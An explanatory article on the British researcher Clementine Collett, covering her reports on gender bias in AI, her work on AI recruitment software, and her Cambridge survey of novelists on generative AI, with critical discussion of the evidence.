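# Clementine Collett: her career and research on AI, work and the creative industries

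## Education and first research on gender and AI, to 2020

Clementine Collett is a British social researcher who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) changes work. She is best known for leading a University of Cambridge study, begun in 2024, of how generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) affects novelists and fiction publishing. Her earlier work, including an Oxford doctorate on recruitment software, was about gender and AI.

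Collett took a BA in Theology at Oxford and then an MPhil in Gender Studies at Cambridge, according to *Clemi Collett*, a profile by the technology festival CogX. She spent a year in consultancy between the two degrees and joined Jesus College, Cambridge, in 2017. Grand Union DTP, the partnership that later gave her a doctoral scholarship, says her master's research explored gender bias in verbal and nonverbal communication in corporate interviews. This was good preparation for studying software that helps judge people.

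She then held two research assistant posts at Cambridge. One was with Jude Browne, a political theorist who writes about structural injustice, roughly meaning injustice for which no single person is liable. The other was at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), an AI research centre. Sarah Dillon, a lecturer in literature and film, directed a programme there on AI, narratives and justice, as CogX's *Dr Sarah Dillon* records. Collett wrote her first report on AI with Dillon.

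### How an AI system comes to carry gender bias

Most current AI systems learn from examples. Developers give a program a large collection of photographs, CVs or sentences, and the program adjusts itself until its outputs fit them. The resulting system can treat women worse than men even if nobody wrote a sexist rule.

Sometimes the examples leave people out, and a program trained on few examples of dark-skinned women will tend to make more mistakes about them. The best-known evidence is the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *AI and Gender* (Collett and Dillon, 2019) quotes the study's error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

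The problem persists, although those figures are now dated. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* summarises a later test by the UK's National Physical Laboratory of the software that British police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns a match. At a lower accuracy setting, the rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. These figures don't show a trend from 2018, because finding a face in a database is a different task from guessing a gender. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident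 Database.

The police case also shows that data is only part of the problem. Documents behind Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* indicate that the bias had been known for more than a year. Police forces argued successfully against a measure to reduce it, because the more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the UK data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the regulator earlier.

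A complete dataset can also do harm if it records unfair past decisions. A hiring tool trained on a firm's previous hires, for example, tends to favour people like them. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women. Collett and Dillon describe a milder case, in which Google Translate defaulted to "he said" when translating from a language without gendered pronouns, because that phrase is more common on the internet than "she said".

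Some bias has little to do with data. Companies chose to give Siri and Alexa female names and voices, and critics, including the legal scholars Nóra Ní Loideáin and Rachel Adams, argue that an obedient female voice reinforces the idea of women as helpers. This harm is much harder to measure than an error rate. In a 2019 talk on the subject, Dillon proposed using history, philosophy and literary studies to widen the evidence for it, which suggests that the evidence was still too narrow.

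### *AI and Gender: Four Proposals for Future Research* (2019)

The report came out of a one-day workshop that the LCFI held with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, on 20 February 2019. The accounting firm PwC helped to pay for it. Collett later wrote in *How does AI impact gender equality?*, published by Jesus College, Cambridge, that she had "helped to convene" the workshop, but the LCFI's *AI and Gender Workshop* lists the five convenors as Dillon and four others. The seventeen speakers, who each gave a ten-minute talk, included computer scientists, historians, lawyers and the sociologist Gina Neff, who later reviewed the report. After the talks, the organisers divided participants into four groups and asked each for at least three ideas for new research.

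Collett and Dillon selected four ideas and developed them into a research agenda, drawing on the talks and published work. It reviews existing findings, identifies gaps in the research and suggests methods, but reports no new data. It also reflects the workshop participants' view of the field, since eight of its nine peer reviewers had attended. Collett and Dillon acknowledge this and call their account of existing work indicative rather than exhaustive.

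**Gender theory and AI practice.** The first proposal starts from the philosopher Judith Butler's idea that people perform gender repeatedly, and that the repetition makes it look natural. Collett and Dillon see a parallel in machines that repeat the same process. The parallel seems loose, since a program that repeats a calculation is not necessarily repeating a social norm. It works better for particular products, such as voice assistants. Adams pointed out that the user summons a female-named helper with a command ("hey Siri") and that the helper exists only to assist.

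The proposed research would apply feminist, queer, trans and postcolonial theory to such designs and would also involve conversations with designers in several countries. Susan Leavy, who studies bias in language data, had said at the workshop that gender theorists and AI developers "are speaking completely different languages". The research was therefore meant to produce practical tools for developers, including advice on when not to build a system.

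**Law and policy.** The worry was that governments would write AI law to promote economic growth and treat equality as an afterthought. As an example, Browne noted that the UK had no public body for AI comparable to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility treatment and connects experts, government and the public. Collett and Dillon proposed interviewing technologists and policymakers, and examining existing statutes such as the Equality Act 2010 for loopholes and hidden assumptions about gender in data and privacy, the design of technology, and labour. They wanted this work to produce specific amendments, because there were already many ethical codes for AI and little sign that anyone was putting them into practice.

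In the ImageNet dataset, 45.4% of the 14 million labelled pictures came from the United States. Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford, told the workshop that this skew led a system to label a white woman in a white wedding dress as a bride, but a North Indian woman in a wedding sari as performance art.

More varied pictures would help with brides, but not with another of the report's examples, the software some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Women reoffend less often than men, so a tool that ignores gender will overstate the risk that women pose. That is unfair to women, but using gender as an input means judging individuals by their sex. Researchers were using more than twenty definitions of fairness, which do not all lead to the same answer. Collett and Dillon therefore proposed settling what fairness should mean for gender equality before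 writing separate guidelines for data in policing, health and finance. They did not include recruitment, although the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had put it on its own list of sectors to examine. The omission is a little surprising, given that AI recruitment became the subject of Collett's doctorate a year later.

**Diversity in the AI workforce.** Collett and Dillon cite a study by the company Element AI of 4,000 researchers who had published at three leading AI conferences in 2017, which found that men had written 88% of the publications. More recent figures are somewhat better, though they measure different things. Women make up 30% of the AI workforce and hold 16% of AI research posts, according to UN Women figures reported in Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UN Women Warns Gender Gap in AI is Hardwiring Bias into Tech* (2026). LinkedIn data in Carrier Management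 (2026) show that women hold 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% elsewhere. They hold 18% of the "member of technical staff" jobs at the centre of the industry, according to Fortune (2026).

In their report, Collett and Dillon cite Teens in AI, a training programme for young people, as an example of a remedy that worked. Its organisers tried gender targets and scholarships for girls, but about 90% of those accepted were still boys. When they hid applicants' identities from the selectors, the split became 50:50. This is one programme's before-and-after account, with no comparison group. Collett and Dillon called for better evidence from randomised trials of diversity schemes, modelled on drug trials, and from focus groups in schools and surveys of employers.

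Collett and Dillon give less scrutiny to the larger claim behind this proposal, that a more diverse workforce will build fairer systems. Their report supports it mostly with expert opinion. They do concede that diversity alone would not be enough, and they warn against treating it as a matter of balancing numbers.

### What became of the proposals

Cambridge took up the first proposal, or something very like it. From September 2020 to September 2022, Browne and Stephen Cave, the LCFI's director, ran a project to connect gender theory with the AI industry and give developers practical tools, according to the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *Gender & Technology Research Project*. Browne and Cave had both attended the workshop and reviewed the report. The overlap of people and aims suggests a link but doesn't establish one, because the centre's description of the project does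 not mention the report. Two researchers on the project, Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth (now McInerney), later wrote a paper questioning whether AI hiring tools remove bias.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists the 2019 report under its research on gender and AI, next to that paper and the book *Feminist AI* (2023). Most of the listed work is theory and criticism, and it includes no randomised trials of diversity schemes and no data guidelines for policing, health or finance. Browne continued the argument about public bodies and devoted a chapter of her *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* (2025) to it.

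Collett had left Cambridge before the Gender & Technology project began. She became Head of Research at The Pipeline, a London consultancy that runs leadership programmes for women and advises companies on diversity. She analysed the data for *Women Count 2020*, the firm's annual count of women on the executive committees of FTSE 350 companies, the largest on the London stock market. Women led 13 of the companies, which the firm calculated as 5%, and held 10% of the executive posts with responsibility for profit and loss, the usual route to chief executive.

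The count of women executives is useful, but the headline claim drawn from it is less reliable. Companies with no women on their executive committees had an average profit margin of 1.5%, against 15.2% where women held more than a third of the seats, and The Pipeline's founders wrote that the gap had cost the economy £47 billion in pre-tax profit. But only 33 companies had no women executives, and the average margin for that group had been 6.1% a year earlier, so the figure is volatile. The comparison also doesn't establish cause and effect, since profitable firms may simply find it easier to recruit and promote women. The Pipeline also sells the programmes that such a finding would encourage companies to buy. The acknowledgements credit Collett with the data analysis, and the £47 billion claim appears in a letter signed by the two founders.

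## Doctorate at Oxford and the report on women's working lives, 2020 to 2024

In October 2020 Collett began a doctorate (DPhil) at the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department that studies how digital technology affects society. She studied gender bias in AI recruitment technology, software that automatically finds, screens, tests or selects job candidates. She was a student there until October 2024, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Clementine Collett*, and had begun a research fellowship at Cambridge by then. She held a Grand Union studentship, with funding from the UK's Economic and Social Research Council, and the Exonian Graduate Scholarship.

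Grand Union DTP gives the fullest description of the research. Collett approached the subject as a sociologist, asking how the design of the software interacts with discrimination, and how decisions about governing it, together with unequal education and opportunity, add to the problem. Neither profile gives the thesis's title, supervisor, method or findings.

In early 2020, the Oxford Internet Institute's notice *Doctoral research opportunity in gender and AI applications open* offered Grand Union funding for a doctorate starting that October. Gina Neff, the sociologist who had reviewed the 2019 report, was to supervise it, with support from the Paris-based Women's Forum for the Economy and Society. The notice doesn't show that Collett took this place, but she later worked with both Neff and the Women's Forum.

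Her project with the Women's Forum was an online panel on 24 November 2021 about AI in human resources, with speakers from technology companies and universities. TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, said on its page *The Use of AI in HR* that both groups had written a lot about the subject but had hardly discussed it with each other. The panel was to cover why recruitment software had emerged, how companies design it, and what it means for discrimination, privacy and consent. The Minderoo AI Challenge Fund paid for the panel.

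### *The Effects of AI on the Working Lives of Women* (2022)

*AI must not make women’s working lives worse*, a post on the OECD's AI website, records that Collett's report with Neff came out on International Women's Day, 8 March 2022. Three international bodies published the report: UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture; the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries; and the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which lends in Latin America and the Caribbean. Neff was by then at Cambridge, and the third author, Livia Gouvea Gomes, worked at the IDB.

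*The Effects of AI on the Working Lives of Women* (Collett, Neff and Gouvea Gomes, 2022) reviews existing research and adds case studies from several countries. Its main claim is that research can't yet give a complete picture of how AI affects women's work, and that the harms the report describes are possible but not inevitable.

They start with the skills that employers want. Women do more of the caring and other face-to-face work that is hard to automate, which should protect them, but they also do most clerical work, which should put them at greater risk. In the US, women make up 70% of the clerical and administrative workforce, and one study put the automation potential of those jobs at 60%. The difference between women's and men's risk also varies by country. In Bolivia, 30% of women and 10% of men had jobs at high risk of automation, while in El Salvador the figures were 29% and 31%.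 The data for both countries come from surveys in 2012 and 2013, so they are a poor guide to the size of the risk today.

Even a helpful tool can widen the gap between men and women. In Rwanda, women farmers use Buy from Women, a UN platform that maps their plots, forecasts their yields and tells them market prices. Haroon Akram-Lodhi, a professor at Trent University in Canada, warned Collett and colleagues against generalising from such successes. Men usually have more money to spend on new technology, and may take over the benefits even of projects meant to help women.

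The report's best evidence is about job advertisements. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an advertisement for a job in science and technology in 191 countries, and men saw it over 20% more often than women did, probably because young women cost online advertisers more to reach. A system designed to get the most views for a given budget will therefore show an advertisement to more men, even if nobody involved wants to exclude women. Software can also expose bias that people have written into advertisements. The IDB used it to search 2.8 million job advertisements in five Latin American countries and found that 8% contained an explicit gender requirement.

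There is less evidence on hiring, and much of it is about speed. Unilever cut its hiring time from four months to four weeks after it adopted two AI systems in 2017. The clearest figure for fairness comes from the advertising company FCB, which reported 19% more women among its new hires after it started hiding candidates' identities until it had scored their tests. This is encouraging, but hiding identities doesn't require AI. There was also no comparison group, so another change at the company may explain the increase.

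In a 2019 survey of 239 large organisations, more than half used newer digital methods to monitor their staff, up from 30% in 2015. Collett and colleagues found little research on how such monitoring affects women in particular. In their hypothetical example, software that scores customer calls ranks men higher because the employer has defined a good call as an assertive one. They also cite a survey of 500 American adults in which women were 49% less likely than men to approve of facial recognition cameras at work. This difference in attitudes does not show that the cameras treat women worse.

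The same chapter describes the harassment of BIA, a chatbot with a woman's name run by the Brazilian bank Bradesco. BIA received 95,000 offensive messages in 2020, and the bank worked with UNESCO to rewrite the chatbot's replies so that they object to the abuse. Collett and colleagues report that the campaign reached 115 million people, but not whether the abuse fell. UNESCO was a partner in the campaign as well as a publisher of the report, which might explain why the account is so favourable.

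They identify lack of time as the main obstacle to training. In every country that one OECD survey examined, more women than men named family responsibilities as the main barrier to further training. Their most promising example is Laboratoria, a Latin American charity that runs a free six-month web development course for young women from poor backgrounds, who repay part of the cost once they have a job. Of its 407 graduates in 2020, 81% found work in the field within six months, and 69% had been out of work when they applied. However, Laboratoria accepted only 6.9% of applicants, so it may have picked women who would have done well anyway.

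The report's executive summary lists six "findings", most of which are recommendations. Collett and colleagues want governments, employers and others to retrain women whose jobs are changing and to bring more women into science and technology. They want designers and regulators to take account of local conditions and to avoid building stereotypes into AI. They also call for cooperation between governments, companies and universities, and for more applied research, which would require companies to disclose how their systems work. These recommendations are vaguer than those in the 2019 report, which included research meant to produce amendments to particular laws. Perhaps vagueness is hard to avoid in a document that three international bodies publish for the whole world.

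Collett and her colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from richer countries and from office work, and that they have very little on low-skilled jobs. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after the report came out, and the report barely mentions generative AI apart from fake pornographic videos and a Gmail feature that referred to an unnamed investor as "him". It predicts that AI could increase demand for "human-only" skills, including creative ones. She and her colleagues warned that such skills are hard to generalise about, but the prediction looks much less reliable now that chatbots can write fiction.

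### How recruitment software works

Collett divides recruitment software into four stages: sourcing, screening, assessment and selection. She explained them in a webinar, which the testing company CodeSignal summarised in *Navigating bias in the AI era*. A hypothetical applicant called Ruth can illustrate where bias can enter. She trained as an accountant at a little-known university, spent two years at home with a child, and now wants to manage a finance team.

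Sourcing software takes data from sites such as LinkedIn and recommends jobs to people, or people to employers. Ruth may never hear about the vacancy if the software doesn't match her to it. LinkedIn found that its system showed open positions to more men than women, because it took account of users' behaviour on the site and men were more often looking for a new job. The company adjusted the system in 2018. Before then, someone like Ruth, with little time to browse vacancies, could have looked uninterested. Other sourcing tools might help her by rewriting the advertisement, since in one experiment words like "competitive" and "dominant" made jobs less appealing to women.

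Screening software compares CVs with the job description. If it was trained on the firm's previous hires, few of whom had taken a career break, it may mark Ruth down for hers. Telling the software to ignore gender may not solve this. Amazon's scrapped recruiting tool still filtered women out when gender was excluded as an input, because of other details, such as courses in women's studies. An employer can guard against some prejudice by hiding Ruth's name, age and photograph from the recruiter, but her CV will still show her university and the two-year gap.

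If she gets through, Ruth might play games, take a test or record a video interview. Assessment software compares her results with the employer's preferred profile, which may be based on its current top performers. The company Pymetrics, for example, uses 20 minutes of games to measure traits such as risk-taking. If the employer's top managers are mostly men who enjoy risk, Ruth could score badly on a trait that has little to do with managing accounts. But a realistic test of the job could be her best chance, because it would let her show skills that her CV understates.

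Selection software helps with the final decision, for instance by checking criminal records or using image recognition on a candidate's social media. Ruth's photographs could reveal her age and her child, which would undo the earlier effort to hide such details. The employer can avoid this by skipping the social media search and judging the finalists against criteria set in advance. But a person usually makes the final choice, and may prefer someone familiar.

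### Can software be fairer than an interviewer?

Collett said in the webinar that there is "never going to be no bias in hiring practices", but that employers can try to reduce it. She thinks whether AI helps depends on how a company designs the system, how its training relates to social realities, and how the employer uses it. She therefore wants people to examine the social assumptions behind each test and question the teams that design it.

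The other speaker, Adam Vassar, was more optimistic. He is Director of Talent Science at CodeSignal, which sells assessments of this kind and so has an interest in the answer. He had spent years writing interview guides and training interviewers, and was disappointed by how much their skill varied. Interviewers ask different questions, judge similar answers differently and favour people like themselves. Software can ask everyone the same questions and score the answers the same way.

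I think this is a good argument against unstructured interviews, but it only deals with inconsistency.

An interviewer's bad day would no longer count against Ruth. But if the questions favour other people, the software will repeat the mistake with every applicant. Vassar partly agrees, since he wants people to set the criteria instead of letting AI invent them. The two speakers differ mainly in emphasis. A lot depends on whether the companies that make and buy these systems do the checking that Collett asks for.

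### What the industry believes

Collett had already put that question to some of them. Between March and May 2023, she and Laura Sartori of the University of Bologna interviewed 17 people at 12 companies in Italy for *Sociotechnical imaginaries of social inequality in the design and use of AI* (Sartori and Collett, 2025). Seven of the companies made recruitment software and five only used it. The two researchers had approached 48 Italian companies, as well as 20 makers of recruitment software in the US and UK, none of which replied. Collett calls this struggle for access "the hustle", and published an article about it in 2023.

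Sartori and Collett sort the answers into three "sociotechnical imaginaries", or shared visions of the future that technology will bring. They name each one after an image from the interviews. The "third eye" is the idea that software assesses candidates more objectively than people do. The "river" is the idea that competition makes the technology unstoppable, so companies have little control over its effects. The "car bonnet" stands for not knowing what goes on inside the machine.

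When Sartori and Collett asked one client in an interview how it made sure that its system didn't perpetuate inequality, the client said it had not considered the question. One maker said that a stutter or an accent made no difference because its software analysed only the transcript, then conceded that the software also analysed emotion from the audio.

Their argument against the "third eye" is more debatable. Several companies believed they had removed bias by hiding personal details and measuring skills. Sartori and Collett reply that skills depend on schooling and background, so a system that measures only skills will still reproduce inequality. One maker told them that 95% of the data scientists selected for jobs were men because 95% of the graduates were. But an employer who picks the best-qualified people from an unequal pool is not discriminating in the usual sense. Software can remove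 a recruiter's prejudice without making the pool more equal, so it helps to treat the two problems separately.

Sartori and Collett conclude that the industry is heading towards hiring that perpetuates inequality. The interviews are good evidence that these companies gave equality a low priority, but they can't show who got hired, and Sartori and Collett acknowledge that they had no data on this. The companies that agreed to talk may also differ from the many that didn't.

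Other researchers have found similar attitudes. Elisabeth Kelan interviewed 69 experts in Britain and abroad about AI at work, according to the University of Essex's *No quick tech fix for AI bias against women job applicants* (2024). The experts accepted that recruitment systems could be biased against women, but mistakenly believed that technical fixes could solve the problem completely. For *New Accelerants of Inequality Regimes*, Emily Yarrow spoke to 21 developers and sellers of hiring software, and she describes apathy about gender equality.

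### Evidence from candidates and recruiters

Research on hiring is more favourable to AI. Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025) reports that AI interviewers have helped job seekers land a role. Candidates found the conversation less natural than one with a person, the software had technical problems in 7% of cases, and about 5% of applicants ended the interview when they realised they were talking to AI. These findings support Vassar's view that an automated interviewer can do the job well. They don't show whether men and women benefit equally, because a system could help candidates overall and still help men more than women.

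Researchers at Monash University in Australia ran field experiments on gender and AI in recruitment, one of them with more than 700 applicants. ArtsHub's *Women believe AI reduces bias in recruitment process* reports that Andreas Leibbrandt, an economist at Monash, concluded that recruiters use AI "as an aid and anchor", which helps remove gender bias from their assessments. ArtsHub objects that the research examines how people respond to AI, not the algorithm behind it.

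That is a limitation, and few studies have yet directly compared how fairly people, AI and the two together choose candidates. But the Monash result fits Collett's claim quite well, because the benefit came from how recruiters used the software. A biased score could presumably anchor their judgment too.

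## The study of generative AI and the novel, 2024 to 2025

Collett was still a doctoral student at Oxford when she moved from studying software that assesses job candidates to studying software that generates text. In May 2024 she began a fellowship at Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD), where Gina Neff, her co-author on the 2022 report, is executive director. The fellowship was funded by Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a UK research programme that awarded 17 such fellowships, according to the Ethox Centre at Oxford. The University of Edinburgh's *Alex Taylor receives BRAID fellowship* describes them as a £2.4 million initiative to help organisations use AI responsibly. Collett's partner organisation was the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research institute.

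According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Research Fellow Clementine Collett awarded a 'Bridging Responsible AI Divides' (BRAID) Fellowship* (2024), Collett set out to investigate whether generative AI would displace novelists or help them, what it might do to their imagination, and how to protect people whose creative work it changes. She planned to use co-design, in which the people affected by a policy or product help to draw it up. She would hold focus groups and interviews and carry out case studies with novelists, publishers, writers' societies, policymakers and technology companies. About 30 people would then meet for a day to work out policies and design ideas.

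In practice the project seems to have been closer to a large consultation with the book trade. Collett held focus groups and interviews around the country and a forum in Cambridge for novelists and publishers, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. By June 2025 she had also met agents, editors, lawyers and policymakers, according to *AI, copyright, and creativity* (Buckley, 2025), a report from a Cambridge seminar. Neither account mentions technology companies. If none took part, the project could co-design policy but hardly technology. Their absence wouldn't be very surprising, since few makers of recruitment software had agreed to talk to Collett two years earlier.

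Collett is a novelist herself, according to Nugent's article in The Independent, *A troubling question has been raised around human authors vs AI*. This probably helped her win other writers' trust. It also gives her a personal interest in the outcome.

### The survey and who answered it

The 2024 plan did not mention a survey, but almost all the figures later reported in the news came from one. Between February and May 2025, 332 "literary creatives", as Collett calls them, answered it anonymously. They were 258 published novelists, 42 people who work in fiction publishing and 32 literary agents. Of the novelists, 90% had traditional publishers and 10% published their own books. The resulting report, *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, came out on 20 November 2025 and is 84 pages long, according to The Bookseller's *Published novelists believe AI will entirely replace authors' work*.

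eWeek's *UK Authors Face 'Existential Threat' Due to AI* and Digital Watch's *Creative industries seek rights protection amid AI surge* both wrongly describe the survey's 332 respondents as authors, though they included agents and publishing staff. The most famous result, that 51% think AI is likely to replace their work entirely, covers only the 258 novelists. Other results, such as those about which genres are at risk, cover all 332 respondents. There are too few agents and publishing staff to say much about either group separately. Even if Collett had picked the 32 agents at random, a result of 50% among them would have a margin of error of 17 percentage points.

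In a random sample of 258 novelists, the 51% figure would have a margin of error of about six points. The true figure would probably lie between 45% and 57%, so it could be less than half. But this calculation only works for random samples, and the University of Cambridge's account doesn't explain how Collett recruited people. Novelists could presumably choose whether to answer, and those worried about AI have more reason to spend time on a survey about it.

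If novelists who expected AI to replace them were a quarter more likely to respond to the survey than those who didn't, the true figure would be about 45%, and the headline would have to change. The same imbalance would barely affect a more lopsided result. For example, the share of novelists who felt "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels would only fall from 97% to 96%. So the survey is much better evidence that novelists dislike AI-written novels than that most of them expect to lose their work.

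The timing may also have affected the answers. The government's consultation on AI and copyright closed in February 2025, just as the survey opened, and The Atlantic reported around the same time that Meta had trained its models on pirated books. In Collett's survey, 59% of novelists said they knew that AI companies had trained models on their work. In an earlier survey of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for British writers, 77% did not know whether their work had been used this way, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*. Many of the society's members don't write novels, and awareness had probably grown between the surveys, but the gap could also mean that Collett's volunteers followed the subject more closely than most writers do.

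### What novelists use AI for

In *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, a summary for IFOW, Collett (2025) writes that 67% of the novelists never use AI. The rest mostly use it for tasks they regard as non-creative. About 20% of novelists use it to look up facts or other general information, and about 8% use it to edit text they wrote without AI.

Novelists object more strongly as AI gets closer to the writing itself. The share who felt extremely negative about using it rose from 30% for looking things up to 43% for editing, 87% for writing short sections and 97% for writing whole novels. Editing divides novelists because many of them consider it deeply creative. The historical novelist Stephen May worried that AI would take the necessary "friction" and "pain" out of a first draft.

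Eighty per cent of all respondents agreed that AI benefits parts of society, so this is not a general hostility to AI. Some of the objections are to how companies make it. Buckley reports that the use of pirated books and the water that data centres consume put many people off. Collett found that many respondents could see a use for AI in non-creative tasks, but wanted developers to train it on licensed work and reduce its environmental harm. These respondents might answer differently if developers made those changes.

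A few novelists use AI much more extensively. One of the report's case studies is Lizbeth Crawford, who writes in genres including fantasy and romance. She treats AI as a writing partner that spots plot holes and trims adjectives. Manthorpe (2025), in *Half of novelists fear AI will replace them entirely, survey finds* for Sky News, reports that she used to write about one novel a year, now writes three and is aiming for five.

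It is hard to tell how unusual Crawford is. Collett told the Cambridge seminar that some writers exchange advice on prompts and on the best models for each kind of writing, but mostly organise online. A survey that reached novelists mainly through publishers or writers' societies could easily miss them. Self-published authors, who don't need to persuade a publisher to accept AI, make up only a tenth of the sample. Some novelists may also hide their use of AI, even in an anonymous survey. This suggests that the true share who use AI was higher than 33%, although nobody can say by how much.

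The mix of respondents also affects the results on attitudes. In a survey of writers from the summer of 2025, those who used AI more viewed it more favourably, according to Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers' Attitudes Toward AI* (2025). Almost all the non-users were concerned about companies training AI on copyrighted text, compared with 61% of advanced users. If Collett's sample contained too few heavy users, it would also make novelists look more opposed to AI than they are. The survey doesn't show that using AI changes people's minds, because writers who like AI are more likely to use it.

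### How novelists lose income

Over a third of the novelists (39%) said that generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to reduce their future income. This can happen even if readers never buy AI-written novels. The median income of a UK author was £7,000 in 2022, so most novelists need other work, and AI can now do much of it. Collett's examples are copywriting, translation, ghostwriting and audiobook narration. A publisher can have AI read a book aloud, or produce the first draft of a translation, for less than it would cost to hire someone. A novelist who loses such jobs may no longer earn enough to take the time to write the next novel.

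Novelists also described more direct competition. Sudowrite and Novelcrafter help people plan and edit novels, while Squibler and Qyx AI Book Creator can draft a whole book. Some respondents felt that the resulting books were flooding the market. Others had found books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written, or AI-generated imitations of their novels. A reader who buys one of these by mistake pays the wrong person and may blame the novelist for a bad book. Amazon now limits how many books a person can self-publish in a day. Some novelists had also received poor ratings from reviews that mixed up characters' names, which they took as a sign that AI had written the reviews.

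Manthorpe wrote that there was little evidence for the claim that AI was replacing novelists' side work, and that the claim could not be verified independently. This is a reasonable complaint about the survey, because a copywriter knows that a client has stopped calling but often doesn't know why. The client may have started using ChatGPT, or may just have cut its budget. The survey had no comparison group, such as novelists whose side work AI can't do, to help separate these explanations. AI also can't explain why novelists were so poor to begin with, because OpenAI only released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

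However, other surveys make the claim about side work more credible. The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed its members in January 2024, and a third of translators said they had lost work to AI, according to Theatrefullstop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing* (2024). The summer 2025 survey in Publishers Weekly included 806 freelancers and employees of small agencies, who do the sort of work that Collett says is disappearing. Nearly half of the freelancers said AI had reduced demand for their work, and about three-quarters of freelancers and corporate employees expected fewer opportunities in future.

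The results are not strictly comparable, since one survey was about demand for freelance work and the other about novelists' income. Both are also weakened by relying on what writers believe caused their losses. But three surveys with different respondents, including two of people who do the work in question, found the same problem. They are unlikely to all be wrong about the direction, even if the exact percentages are unreliable.

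Evidence from the wider creative industries also supports this, though it is less independent. Queen Mary University of London's *Action needed to protect our creative future* reports that the CREAATIF project spoke to 335 freelance creative workers and found that generative AI was already having profound effects. IFOW and BRAID were behind that project as well, and it worked with four unions, including the Society of Authors.

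AI has also brought some writers more work. In the Publishers Weekly survey, 21% of advanced users reported higher demand. The University of Cambridge's account includes no equivalent figure for novelists. Crawford presumably hopes to earn more from three novels a year than from one, and a complete account of AI's effect on novelists' incomes must include writers like her.

### Replacement, genre and originality

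The 51% figure is a forecast and doesn't mean that AI had replaced half of the novelists by 2025. The university's account gives no date for the forecast, so nobody can check whether the novelists were right. Digital Watch understated the figure as "nearly half".

Novelists, publishers and agents told Collett that the purpose of a novel is to explore human complexity, and many of them believed that AI can't understand what it means to be human. Many novelists still expected AI to replace them, and the most plausible reason is price. Tracy Chevalier, who wrote *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, argued in response to the report that publishers will choose AI novels if they are cheaper to produce, because they involve no advances or royalties. She expected readers to then buy them for the same reason that they buy machine-made jumpers instead of hand-knitted ones. Some of Collett's respondents imagined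 a two-tier market in which human novels become a luxury and AI fiction is cheap or free.

This argument depends only on readers finding AI novels good enough for the price, even if a good novelist writes better ones. Nugent had a free AI tool write an opening sentence in the style of Ian McEwan, and judged it too florid but a passable imitation to the average reader. One sentence is a much easier test than a novel. The jumper comparison also has a weakness, since a paperback by a human author is already fairly cheap and takes many hours to read. Saving a few pounds may not matter much to someone who cares who wrote it. Tobi Coventry, a debut novelist whom Nugent interviewed, thinks people will always want to know that a person wrote the book.

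The main uncertainty is therefore what readers want. Collett surveyed people who write and sell novels but did not survey readers. She acknowledged this gap at the seminar and called for research on how readers will receive books written with AI.

Of the 332 respondents, 66% called romance authors "extremely threatened", 61% said so of thriller writers and 60% of crime writers. They considered literary fiction the safest. The usual explanation is that genre novels follow a formula, which makes them easier to imitate. Collett told The Independent that this overlooks how good many genre writers are at surprising their readers. Many respondents may not write or publish the genres they were judging.

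Speed may be a better explanation than formula. Romance fans read a lot of books, and Nugent suggests that they want more than even prolific authors can supply. Coral Hart, who self-publishes romance novels for the Kindle, found that the algorithm favours authors who can release a book at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). A human author could therefore lose out to AI even if her books were more original and better written. Literary novelists, who often take years over a book, don't compete on speed in the same way.

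Respondents also predicted that fiction would lose originality in its content, style and language, because a model trained on centuries of existing text tends to repeat what is common in it, including stereotypes. Collett mentioned at the seminar that AI models overuse words like "tapestry" and "multifaceted", and wondered whether people would pick up the habit. Respondents also feared that children who rely on AI for creative tasks would not develop their imagination and critical thinking.

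Some respondents predicted the opposite reaction, a boom in experimental fiction as novelists try to prove that they are human. Both could happen, with blander books at the cheap end of the market and stranger ones elsewhere. The survey recorded only opinions, so it can't show how fiction will change. A researcher could test these predictions by comparing the vocabulary and plots of novels from before and after 2022.

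### What has changed since spring 2025

Some novelists told Collett that mere suspicion of using AI could damage their reputation, a worry that now looks well founded. By November 2026 publishers were cutting ties with authors accused of using it, according to Dancey-Downs's Prospect article *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*. That month the author Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denied that she had used AI to write her novel *Wild Horse Country*, which an agent had reportedly dropped. She said that she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Novelists who don't use AI may now need to keep such records.

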